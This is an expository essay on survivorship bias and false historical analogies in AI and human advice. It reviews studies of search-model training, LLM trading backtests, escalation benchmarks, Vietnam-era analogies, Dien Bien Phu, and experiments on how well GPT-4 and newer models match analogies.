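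Some increase in the rating is also rational. If 93 percent of good options have a trait and nothing is known about the bad ones, the trait might be a strong signal or no signal at all. The best answer is "can't tell," but the scale runs only from unimportant to important. The score therefore combines survivorship bias with a reasonable response to missing information. A fairer test would let the model ask how common the trait is among bad options and record how often it asked.

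All 20 models are now at least two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. They do suggest a simple precaution of giving the advisor the failure rate whenever someone knows it. The strongest models used that figure well when they had it, much as the newer models in Nakayashiki's experiment relied on the log after a lucky success.

### Training a search model without the hard questions

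Missing examples in training data affect the model itself, so they are harder to fix than a figure missing from a question. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, measured this effect in web search. MS MARCO is a large collection of questions and web passages that developers use to train search models. To build it, its makers usually showed human assessors ten passages that a single search system had found for each question. If none contained an answer, the question had no correct passage for a model to learn from, so developers left it out. This removed 38 percent of the questions in the training set and 45 percent in the evaluation set.

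Gupta and MacAvaney read 150 of the removed questions and found only four that were badly formed. They then took 50 well-formed questions that the assessors had correctly marked as unanswered, and searched the same collection with newer systems. The best system returned an answer in its first ten results for 34 of them. The collection had kept the questions that were easy for an older system. Its mix of topics was also skewed, because developers removed 47 percent of the questions about numbers but only 28 percent of those about places.

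The researchers couldn't train a model on the missing questions because nobody had labelled the answers, so they made the filter stricter and measured the effect. They trained one model only on examples where the older system had ranked the correct passage first, and another on examples where it had ranked the passage in the top five. Compared with a model trained on the whole collection, these models did up to 9.9 percent worse on tests with more complete labels from the same source, and up to 3.5 percent worse on a different set of documents. Performance generally improved as the filter became looser, which suggests that a model trained without the original filter would have done better still.

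For comparison, they used a model that other researchers had released, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. The size of the effect also can't be applied to military advice, because finding a passage is very different from choosing a plan. But the harm in this experiment had nothing to do with luck. Every remaining example was a correct answer to a real question, and the model still did worse because the difficult cases were missing. A military archive could have the same defect if it kept only operations with clear results and explanations.

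### Restoring failed firms to trading tests

Finance is better suited to studying missing failures because historical records list the companies whose shares once traded, including those that later went bankrupt and were delisted. Researchers can add these companies to a backtest, which simulates a trading strategy on past prices.

Few researchers who work on language models discuss survivorship bias. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025. Two (1.2 percent) mentioned survivorship bias, while 26.8 percent mentioned look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available at the time, including a model's memory of later events. The review counted mentions, so some of the other papers may have used complete lists of firms without saying so.

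A backtest that leaves out failed firms overstates returns, much as the survivors in Denrell's example made risk look profitable. Kong and colleagues add that questions drawn from news coverage also underrepresent failed firms, because companies that quietly disappear get little attention. They also cite research in which language models favoured the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicted. Training text full of successful firms could cause this preference, though large companies may also be safer investments.

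Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested two trading systems built on language models, FinMem and FinAgent. The original studies had covered about six months and five or six stocks, including Tesla and Amazon, which were already famous for their past gains. The retest covered two decades and more than 100 stocks, including delisted firms.

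FinMem's results weakened under further testing. Its developers reported a 62 percent gain on Tesla over six months in which the share price fell by 20 percent. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on the same dates, they got 20 percent with one language model and 5 percent with another. Over the longer period, FinMem earned 42 percent a year on Tesla, compared with 38 percent for simply holding the shares, but on Netflix it earned 13 percent, compared with 24 percent for holding. On randomly chosen stocks it lost 0.09 percent a year, while holding them earned 6.7 percent. FinAgent did somewhat better, earning 4.5 percent on the random stocks. On stocks with strong recent gains it earned 14 percent, compared with 10 percent for holding them, although its return relative to risk was lower.

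Survivorship bias cannot explain all of this, because the first drop occurred with the same stock and the same dates. The later tests changed the period, the number of stocks and the treatment of failed firms, so the contribution of each is unknown. Li and colleagues cite earlier estimates that leaving out failures distorts returns by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year, far less than the declines they observed. Picking famous winners is a much stronger filter than leaving out bankrupt firms. Simply holding Tesla, which took no trading skill, earned 38 percent a year. Measuring the effect of failed firms alone would require running one strategy over the same years with and without them.

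A sample with missing failures can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) searched for profitable strategies with two language models and reported a null result, even though its list of shares omitted nearly all delisted firms. Omitting those firms makes active strategies look better, so the null result is more convincing. However, the study period, 2017 to 2025, makes it less convincing, because strong rises in gold and share prices put strategies that move in and out of the market at a disadvantage.

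### Caution, orthodoxy or escalation

In Li and colleagues' backtests, the language-model strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. People who write about military AI often expect it to err in one direction. Salinas and Gioe, for example, expect AI advice to make commanders cautious.

In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, expects learning from historical data to make AI advisors orthodox. He describes a loop that starts when planners build their assumptions about an enemy into a system, which then learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions. The system can still generate unlikely scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores, and they end up in annexes that commanders don't read. Officers under time pressure accept whatever agrees with doctrine, and the system's tendency to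 agree with its users strengthens the effect. Orthodox advice need not be cautious. In one of Srivatsan's examples, a commander prefers air strikes to diplomacy, and the AI supplies target lists to match.

Srivatsan's main evidence is the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. He writes that data from 2015 to 2024 suggested Iran would fight through proxies and avoid direct economic warfare, so AI systems rated a closure of the Strait of Hormuz as unlikely. Iran then effectively closed the strait. This account of a failure is plausible, but it rests on one war that he examined after knowing the result. As with the charge at Little Round Top, the event alone does not prove the low estimate wrong, and enemies who changed their methods have also surprised planners without AI. To show that the software made matters worse, he would need to compare plans made with it to plans officers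 made without it.

The argument also does not involve training on victories. The historical data in the Hormuz example are a record of Iran's past behaviour. Adding missing failures would not help, because even a complete record would contain few examples of something Iran had not yet done. One of Srivatsan's proposals does apply to survivorship bias, though. He recommends running several systems with different assumptions, because agreement between systems that share the same doctrine is not independent confirmation. Two advisors that learned from the same celebrated battles could likewise agree and both be wrong.

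*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and found evidence of escalation. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, agreements and alliances, and the researchers inserted different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. In a typical crisis scenario, a state could accept an unfavourable border treaty or send troops into the disputed area.

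Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to refrain from it, but usually chose a threat when the question offered one. The models were also more likely to recommend escalation to the United States and Britain than to Russia or China. These results don't amount to a general bias toward conflict, since every model recommended cooperation to the five major powers more than 75 percent of the time in questions about international agreements.

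The benchmark measures preferences and cannot identify mistakes. Jensen and colleagues state that their scenarios have no objectively correct answers, so a model that recommends force more often than another might be reckless or right. Their summary for policymakers, CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, attributes the differences between countries to the training data, but the study did not test this. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B on much the same text, yet the 8B model chose force 26 percent more often, which suggests that the training text is not the whole explanation.

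In theory, too, neither caution nor escalation would reveal that a model had learned from victories. In the 1,000 invented battles, a model that copied all the victories would use bold plans less often than the commanders did and look cautious, while one that copied only the celebrated victories would use them far more often and look reckless. Boldness is also different from escalation, since a peace offer can be daring when a blockade is the routine choice.

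To separate these causes, researchers could continue training three copies of one model on accounts of the same invented wars. They would give one copy all the battles, another only the victories, and the third only the victories a storyteller would choose. They would then ask each copy for advice on new battles from those wars. Because the researchers had set every plan's success rate, they could measure how much each way of selecting battles worsened the advice and in which direction it erred.

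## False analogy and the record of policymakers

An AI advisor that had learned from every battle, lost or won, could still mislead an officer by comparing her situation with a past one that worked differently. Political leaders have made the same mistake, and scholars have studied it for more than fifty years.

### An analogy as an argument

A historical analogy is an argument with two stated premises and a conclusion:

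1. The source case had features F and outcome O.
2. The target case also has features F.
3. So the target case will probably have outcome O.

The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated premise that the features in F brought about O in the source case and that nothing in the target case prevents them from doing so again. In a false analogy, both stated premises can be true while this one is false.

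Suppose an advisor tells the officer that Hannibal's smaller army surrounded a larger one on open ground, and that she should try an envelopment because she also faces a larger force on open ground. The comparison is accurate, but it leaves out the reasons historians usually give for Hannibal's victory. His better cavalry drove off the Roman horsemen and attacked the infantry from behind, and the Romans had packed their infantry so tightly that most of them could not fight. If the officer has nothing fast enough to get behind the enemy, she lacks the means Hannibal used to overcome his smaller numbers.

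Surface similarities between battles, such as numbers and terrain, are easy to see, while structural similarity lies in the causes that produce the outcome. A battle in which a column of tanks gets behind an army may be structurally closer to Cannae than many ancient infantry battles are, even though the tanks look nothing like ancient cavalry.

The distinction also matters for base rates. Suppose 100 outnumbered commanders attempt an envelopment. Of the 30 with a faster force than the enemy, 24 win. Of the other 70, seven win. The overall success rate is 31 percent, but it is 80 percent for commanders with a faster force and 10 percent for the rest. If the officer lacks a faster force and counts every outnumbered commander as comparable, her estimate will be about three times the correct figure, even with a complete record.

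An analogy can also mislead if the source case only seems to have turned out well. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Britain. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

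Stating the hidden premise makes an analogy easier to challenge. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Nazi Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, and Hitler soon took more. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) discusses critics who compare that agreement with proposals that Ukraine give up territory to Russia. Anyone who makes this comparison assumes that the differences between the two cases are unimportant, including that Russia has nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany did not. That assumption can be defended, but doing so takes far more argument than just calling Ukraine another Munich.

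### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's administration began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent large numbers of American troops to the South. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that three analogies can explain these choices.

Khong, quoted in Mumford's *Parallels, prescience and the past* (2015), lists six tasks for which leaders use analogies. An analogy helps them decide what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and what they might do. It then helps them evaluate each option by predicting its chance of success, judging whether it is morally right and identifying its dangers. Officials who compared Vietnam with different past events therefore reached different conclusions about it.

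| Source case | How officials saw Vietnam | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–1953 | A communist North attacking a non-communist South | Intervene, but keep the war limited so that China stays out |
| Munich, 1938 | An aggressor testing whether others will resist | Refuse concessions, because they would lead to a larger war |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | A Western army fighting a determined nationalist movement | Limit the commitment or withdraw, because the war is probably unwinnable |

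The Korean analogy matters most in Khong's account because it helps explain both why and how the administration intervened. The Munich analogy gave officials a reason to fight but no guidance on how much force to use. China had entered the Korean War in late 1950 as American forces approached its border. Officials who remembered this had a reason to prefer gradual bombing and troop increases to the harsher options some commanders wanted.

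George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, attacked the Korean analogy in an October 1964 memorandum. The Korean War had begun with a massive invasion across a border, he wrote, and the United States had fought with a United Nations mandate in support of a stable government. South Vietnam faced slow infiltration and an internal rebellion, and its governments kept collapsing. Ball also warned that the Americans could repeat the French defeat. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied in June 1965 that France's situation had been different, citing its position as a colonial power and its political divisions at home, among other differences.

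Both men could point to real differences, but to settle the argument they would have needed to know which ones affected the outcome. The weakness of the government in Saigon probably did, since foreign troops could win battles but could not easily give that government popular support.

Khong draws on cognitive psychology to explain why leaders often choose poor analogies. People most easily recall events that are recent, vivid or part of their own lives, and they tend to match cases by visible features. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, for example, had been responsible for East Asian policy at the State Department when the Korean War began. Once people adopt an analogy, they also read ambiguous reports as confirming it and contrary ones as exceptions, so they can hold on to it despite criticism as detailed as Ball's.

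In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed that superficial likenesses to past events can influence people's judgement of a crisis. He gave students a description of an invented international crisis and varied details that had no bearing on the right response. In one version, officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fled in boxcars. In another, the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall and the refugees fled in small boats. Students who read the first version, which recalled the Second World War, favoured stronger intervention than those who read the second, which recalled Vietnam.

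### A French victory and its copy

Dien Bien Phu, which Ball's side used as a warning, began as an attempt to repeat a French victory. In late 1952 General Raoul Salan, the French commander in Indochina, turned the highland village of Na San into a fortified camp to stop General Vo Nguyen Giap's Vietnamese army from advancing towards Laos. Goscha's *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ* describes 12,000 troops behind 5,000 mines and more than 1,000 tons of barbed wire, with an airstrip for supplies. Giap attacked on 30 November. His soldiers ran into mines and machine-gun fire while French aircraft bombed them freely, and he called off the assault within days.

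General Henri Navarre took over in May 1953. According to Goscha, he was confident he could handle a new advance in the highlands as Salan had, by flying in several thousand elite troops, fortifying a camp, supplying it by air, winning and then leaving if necessary. The French built their next camp in the valley of Dien Bien Phu. Giap's army attacked in March 1954, shelled the camp for almost two months and captured it on 7 May.

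Na San and Dien Bien Phu were similar on the surface. Both were remote highland positions with an airstrip, and both faced the same enemy. But the French had held Na San largely because the attackers lacked the artillery to destroy the camp and close its airstrip. By 1954 the attackers had that artillery. The end of the fighting in Korea in July 1953 had freed China to send many more trucks, heavy guns and anti-aircraft weapons, and the Vietnamese had organised tens of thousands of labourers to keep supplies moving. Navarre had not believed that either could be done on the necessary scale.

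The French victory itself helped cause this change. UQAM's *Na San, Battle of*, an entry in a dictionary of the Indochina War, recounts that Giap sent intelligence teams back to study the camp, and that the Vietnamese and their Chinese advisers then worked out what they would need to take another one. A defeated enemy has good reason to fix what caused the defeat, so a victory can become a worse guide to the next battle.

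The first premise of the analogy was also doubtful, because Na San was a success only if one counts the battle and ignores the camp's purpose. Salan had built the camp to block an advance, but Giap marched around it and entered Laos a few months later. Goscha calls the victory pyrrhic.

Na San explains only part of the disaster. Navarre needed a way to protect Laos, and he might have underestimated Giap's artillery even without the precedent. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, treats the hope of another Na San as recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest events. The precedent probably influenced the form of the plan more than the decision to fight in the highlands.

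Dien Bien Phu then became a celebrated victory itself. Frantz Fanon, who supported Algeria's struggle for independence from France, wrote in 1961 that colonised peoples had been asking how to bring about another Dien Bien Phu. Goscha notes that the Vietnamese fought there with a modern army of seven divisions, and that no other war of decolonisation produced a comparable battle.

A similar sequence followed the CIA's overthrow of Guatemala's government in 1954. A few hundred invaders succeeded because the army refused to fight and radio propaganda convinced Guatemalans that a major invasion was under way. ADST, an association that records the history of American diplomacy, writes that President Eisenhower called the plan a template for removing other communist governments. *Secret History*, which the historian Nick Cullather wrote for the CIA, concludes that the success encouraged a complacency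 that proved fatal at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when Cuba's forces did fight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* says that officials often try to repeat their successes. They can usually see that a policy succeeded, but it is much harder to tell whether the reason was good judgement or luck.

### Do leaders decide by analogy or only justify?

These accounts assume that analogies influence decisions. Leaders may instead choose a policy for other reasons and then look for a precedent that makes it sound wise. In that case, better analogies would improve how leaders justify their policies without improving the policies themselves.

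Mumford argues that this has become more common since the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In his view, the ideology of President George W. Bush's administration guided its choice of comparisons, such as the one between Saddam Hussein and Hitler. Opponents did the same when they called Iraq another Vietnam. In 2007 Bush used the Vietnam comparison to argue that leaving Iraq would be worse than leaving Vietnam, because this time the enemy would follow the Americans home. When people use the same war to defend opposite policies, they are probably not choosing those policies because of the war.

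Some of Mumford's own examples fit Khong's view better. At a National Security Council meeting on the day after the 2001 attacks, Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. The meeting had no public audience, but officials also try to persuade one another in private, so a private remark is only moderate evidence that an analogy shaped someone's thinking.

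The disagreement is about whether leaders would have chosen differently if another case had come to mind. Khong's best evidence is that the Korean analogy fits the particular option Johnson chose. If officials had wanted only a justification for fighting, Munich would have been enough. But they also had current reasons to be careful about China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. An official worried about China might have recommended the same limits and mentioned Korea only as an illustration. Gilovich's experiment avoids this problem because he controlled which details each student read. It shows that irrelevant reminders of a past war can change a recommendation, though his students had no policy to defend and nothing at stake.

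Researchers have better evidence on how analogies affect the public. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about invented crises in 2030. In one, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Some participants read only the proposal, while others also read the president's comparison with Munich. Other scenarios paired a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban Missile Crisis, and mass killings in Myanmar with the Bosnian War.

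On average, adding an analogy increased the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. Belief that the policy would succeed rose by 7.8 points. The largest increase, 14.2 points, was in favourable views of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history. An AI advisor that cites precedents might gain trust in the same way, but the experiments didn't test advice from software.

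In the first two experiments, the comparison group read no justification, so part of the effect may come from hearing any reason. The third experiment added other reasons, and the Munich analogy worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but Blair and colleagues found no clear difference between it and a recommendation from government experts. None of the experiments compared a sound analogy with a false one, so they cannot show how well people tell the two apart.

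The researchers also described the Bosnian intervention to some people as a success that saved lives and to others as a failure that came too late. They expected the failure to be more persuasive, because people tend to give more weight to bad events, but found no evidence that it was. Earlier studies disagree about which kind of case leaders prefer, and Blair and colleagues cite both an argument that people concentrate on past failures and work in which foreign policy elites reason from past successes.

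### Testing analogies as forecasts

Far fewer researchers have studied whether analogies lead to accurate predictions than whether they persuade people. In 2002, the political scientist Philip Schrodt looked for evidence on how accurately analogies predict foreign policy decisions compared with other methods, and found none.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a method meant to stop experts from settling on one convenient case. It has five steps:

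1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target case, with a list of possible outcomes if feasible.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible.
4. The expert lists how each one resembles and differs from the target, rates its similarity from 0 to 10 and matches its outcome to one on the list.
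5. The administrator applies a fixed rule to produce a forecast.

The test used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as its prediction. For example, one expert compared a hostile bid for a telecommunications company with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The bank takeover had gone through, so the prediction was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

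The researchers used eight real conflicts and disguised those that had already happened, to make experts less likely to know the outcome. They also discarded eight responses from people who recognised a case. The percentages below are averages across the eight conflicts.

| Basis of the forecast | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | – |
| Unaided expert judgement | 32% | 106 |
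| Structured analogies | 46% | 97 |
| One analogy only | 38% | 53 |
| Two or more analogies | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, but eight conflicts are too few to show where the method works. The 60 percent figure is also very uncertain because it rests on only 23 forecasts. Only one of the conflicts was between states, a dispute over water from a dam. The others included a nurses' pay claim, artists' occupation of a gallery, and a threatened strike by professional athletes. The method did best in the water dispute, with 92 percent of forecasts correct compared with 50 percent for unaided experts. Without that case, the overall averages fall to 39 percent for structured analogies and 29 percent for unaided experts.

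The two groups of experts differed in more than method. Green and Armstrong did not assign people to methods at random, and when experts given the structured instructions could not think of any analogy, the researchers counted their forecasts as unaided. The experts who did supply analogies may have known more about such conflicts. But experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, so general experience probably doesn't explain the gap.

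A comparison within the same group of experts avoids part of this problem. In 22 cases, experts made a personal prediction that contradicted their own analogies, and 25 percent of those predictions were correct. Applying the rule to the same experts' analogies produced correct predictions 45 percent of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can know a useful precedent and still give it too little weight.

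The researchers also tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies. Each was right only 39 or 40 percent of the time, less often than relying on each expert's closest case. This result is weak evidence against using base rates, because the cases that experts happen to remember are not a complete list. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how much a fuller list can help. Members of his team expected to need 18 to 30 months to prepare a school curriculum, but it took them eight years. When Kahneman asked an experienced member about similar projects, the man recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years.

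Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, compared several methods on eight conflicts and found role-playing more accurate than analogies. When students acted out the roles of the parties, their decisions matched the real ones 62 percent of the time. Structured analogies were right 45 percent of the time, and game theorists were right about a third of the time.

### A literature built on failures

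Most research on political analogies is much less favourable to them than these forecasting results are. The historian Ernest May wrote in the 1970s that policymakers choosing an analogy usually "seize upon the first that comes to mind", and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that they focus more on what happened than on why. Mouritzen's *'Don't mention the war'* (2025) presents four cases in which lessons from the world wars misled leaders, and concludes that any analogy from a political leader should set off alarm bells.

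This literature may suffer from survivorship bias in reverse, because historians are drawn to disasters. Suppose governments make 300 major decisions with the help of a strong analogy and 100 without one, and that 30 percent of the first group fail and 40 percent of the second. Then 90 decisions fail with an analogy and 40 fail without one. A historian who studies only the failures will find an analogy behind 69 percent of them and may conclude that analogies are dangerous, even though they made failure less likely.

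Outcome bias can add to the problem, because writers may call a precedent a false analogy when the policy fails and praise the leader for learning from history when it succeeds. The standard example of using history well is President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. The Strategist notes that Barbara Tuchman's book on the outbreak of the First World War influenced his approach. The crisis ended peacefully, but one famous success is no more representative of how policymakers use history than four failures are.

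The case studies still show in detail how leaders come to rely on badly matched precedents. Mouritzen also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on his four cases. Leaders typically refer to their own country's last major war, and important conditions have usually changed since then. But an officer cannot learn from the case studies how often analogies mislead, or whether leaders who avoid them do better.

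To answer those questions, researchers would need a list of decisions compiled without regard to how they turned out, such as those a government made in every crisis of a certain kind over several decades. The list would have to include decisions made without any prominent analogy. Researchers would identify the analogies from documents written before the outcome, and people who did not know the result would judge how well each analogy fitted the situation. The researchers would also have to define success in advance, since a case like Na San counts as a victory or a failure depending on the definition.

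Even then, confounding could distort a simple comparison of failure rates. Mumford writes that policymakers rely on analogies more during crises, so researchers would have to compare decisions of similar difficulty. They would also need about 350 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30 and 40 percent.

Green and Armstrong cite a study of Senate hearings on the first American programme of development aid, which found that a third of the testimony was based on analogies. The researcher counted analogies across a whole set of hearings instead of looking for one behind a known disaster. Researchers could do similar counts for many decisions, which would at least show how common analogies are when policies succeed.

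### The remedies of Neustadt and May

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt taught officials at Harvard how to use history and published their methods in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They assumed that leaders would reason by analogy no matter what scholars advised, so they offered quick checks for busy officials.

Neustadt and May recommend sorting what people believe about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they presume. They also recommend writing down how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs, before discussing what to do. Finally, they suggest asking colleagues what odds they would give on an important presumption, because a vague "probably" can hide large disagreements.

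Another check is named after Russell Alexander, a public-health doctor. In 1976 American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and planned to vaccinate the whole population. Alexander asked what new evidence would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead. Officials never properly answered him, and the pandemic did not come. The Strategist recommends similarly asking what new evidence would make an analogy implausible.

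The checks would have separated what Navarre knew in late 1953, when he planned the camp at Dien Bien Phu, from what was unclear and what he presumed. He knew that the camp at Na San had held and that the fighting in Korea had stopped. It was unclear how much more equipment China would send. He presumed that the Vietnamese could not bring heavy guns into the highlands or supply a long siege there. Alexander's question would then have led his staff to decide in advance which reports of guns or trucks on the roads should make them abandon Dien Bien Phu. Such a list is much easier to fill in correctly after learning how the battle ended.

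Other writers recommend comparing several cases. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests two to four, and treats an analogy as the start of an inquiry into similarities and differences. Mouritzen recommends using at least two competing analogies, partly to prevent groupthink. Experts who supplied two or more analogies were more accurate, which fits this advice, although they may also have known more. Green and Armstrong searched for earlier tests of any structured use of analogies and found none, so for almost twenty years no published study had measured whether the checks in *Thinking in Time* improve decisions.

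## How AI models choose historical analogies

A language model that offers a historical precedent has to retrieve past cases that might be relevant and check whether the causes behind each outcome also exist in the present situation. The officials Khong studied often failed at both, because they recalled the most vivid wars and compared visible features rather than causes.

Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a drone maker that plans to keep ownership of its drones and charge customers by the flight hour. Managers easily think of razors and blades, since both businesses combine a durable product with recurring income. But razor companies profit from the blades, while maintenance and spare parts would cost the drone maker money. Rolls-Royce is a closer match because it keeps ownership of some of its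 jet engines, charges airlines by the hour and bears the risk of breakdowns. Fewer managers would think of it, because jet engines and drone rentals don't look alike.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide to similar causes

Retrieval software usually turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. It then returns the cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the request. This works well for finding candidates, because accounts of similar events tend to share words, but poorly for matching causes. The fact that decided a battle may take up one clause in a ten-page account, and changing one word can reverse it, as in "their cavalry was faster" and "their cavalry was slower."

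Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, measured this problem using competition mathematics. For each of 500 queries, the software had to find the one equivalent problem in a collection of 117,088, which also contained problems that looked similar but involved different mathematics. When the wording differed only slightly, the better of two commercial-grade systems ranked the right problem first 12 percent of the time and among the first ten 98 percent of the time. When the wording differed a lot, it never ranked the right problem first and ranked it among the first ten 55 percent of the time. In one case, a copy of the query with a single inequality reversed ranked above the true equivalent.

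The lookalikes were planted to mislead the software, so real archives may be easier to search. But the software also did badly on records of simulated household tasks, such as heating food and putting it away, which had no planted lookalikes. The best system ranked a record of the same kind of task first 75 percent of the time. When the record also had to involve a different object and a different container, the figure fell to 11 percent, slightly below the 14 percent expected by chance. An officer who describes tanks getting behind an army could have similar trouble finding Cannae.

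A language model can reread the ten closest search results and pick the best. This recovered 5 to 63 percent of the possible improvement in mathematics and 43 to 76 percent in the household tasks, depending on the model and the search system. The three models were fairly small or cheap, so stronger models may do better, but they still can't pick a case that the first search didn't return.

### GPT-4 and 199 students

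Psychologists have studied how people retrieve analogies since 1980, when Gick and Holyoak asked participants how a doctor could destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding tissue. The participants had first read about a general who split his army into small groups that converged from several directions. According to *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), few used the story until the researchers told them it might help. After that hint, everyone in one experiment solved the problem, and 76 percent in another at least partly solved it.

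Those participants had one useful story and didn't have to reject a misleading one. Puranam and colleagues made the task more realistic by giving 199 business students two stories and then one of two problems.

In the radiation story, a doctor aims several weak beams at a tumour from different angles. The story fits the problem of a factory with more supplies than either its road or its railway can carry alone, because the factory can send smaller loads by several routes at once.

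The other story illustrates survivorship bias. Shipwrecked sailors reported that dolphins had pushed them to land, but dolphins push swimmers in every direction, and only the sailors pushed towards land survived to report it. The story fits the problem of a company that piloted a voluntary training programme. Employees who finished became 23 percent more productive on average, so the company made the training compulsory, and productivity fell by 8 percent. Employees who found the pilot useless had been free to quit, so the 23 percent figure covered only those who stayed.

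The students worked on their problem without help and then received a hint that they could use one of the stories. GPT-4 followed the same procedure in 60 separate trials, and the researchers analysed half of them with the hint. For each answer, they recorded which stories the respondent claimed to have used.

| | Used the right story | Used the wrong story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no hint | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
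| Students, no hint | 16 of 107 (15%) | 4 of 107 (4%) |
| GPT-4, hint | 30 of 30 (100%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Students, hint | 30 of 92 (33%) | 12 of 92 (13%) |

Recall is the share of relevant analogies that a person or model uses, and precision is the share of the analogies used that are relevant. With the hint, GPT-4 had a recall of 100 percent for both stories, but its precision was 52 percent for the radiation story and 50 percent for the dolphins. The students had lower recall, at 26 and 39 percent, but higher precision, at 67 and 75 percent.

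GPT-4 used both stories in 29 of the 30 hinted trials, although the hint mentioned only one. A program that always used both would get almost the same scores, so the experiment gives little evidence that GPT-4 could tell the stories apart, though it doesn't prove that it couldn't. The researchers suspect that the model used both stories because they had supplied both. A version that forced it to choose one would have tested this.

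Most of GPT-4's false analogies were based on surface similarity. In one answer to the factory problem, it drew on the dolphins and suggested using underwater drones to transport goods. The students' errors more often involved the wrong cause. One student gave a coherent but incorrect explanation, comparing the training to a strong beam that cures one part of the body and damages another.

GPT-4 solved the problems despite the irrelevant stories. With the hint, it solved both in every trial, while 9 percent of students solved the factory problem and 37 percent solved the training problem. GPT-4 also solved the training problem in 14 of 15 trials without the hint, so it could recognise survivorship bias when nobody had mentioned it. But that problem stated that employees could quit, whereas a collection of famous victories usually contains no such clue about what is missing.

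### Do newer models still misapply analogies?

GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models show only part of the same pattern. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026), the published version of the study, reports 512 trials on eight models. With a hint, recall was still close to 100 percent. Models that reason step by step before answering came close to the students' precision and solved 60 to 80 percent of the problems. Their remaining false analogies were internally coherent, which could make them harder to spot than a suggestion about underwater drones. The journal accepted the paper in September 2025, so these models are also more than a year old.

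Later models also match analogies better in tests. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, asked models to rate how well each of 20 short stories paralleled a given one. The true parallels illustrated the same proverb as the given story, while some of the others resembled it only on the surface. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rated a true parallel above a false one 89 percent of the time, while two small Llama models did no better than chance. A shared proverb is a looser link than a shared cause, so this result may overstate how well the models would match battles.

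*GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match pictures to stories that share an abstract pattern, such as repetition or nesting. With four stories to choose from, GPT-5.2 was right 44 percent of the time and GPT-5.5, released some months later, was right 72 percent of the time. Models sometimes chose the wrong story even when, in separate questions, they had correctly named the pattern in the picture and in every story. An advisor might likewise describe the causes of several battles correctly and still recommend the wrong one as a precedent. A user can check for this by asking the advisor to describe each case separately and comparing the descriptions with its choice.

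Models that act on their own can also apply an old solution without checking whether it fits. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a programming agent memories of earlier tasks from the same software project. The memories helped it solve some tasks that it had usually failed, but made it fail others that it could solve without them. These failures occurred mainly because the agent reused a memory without reassessing whether it applied.

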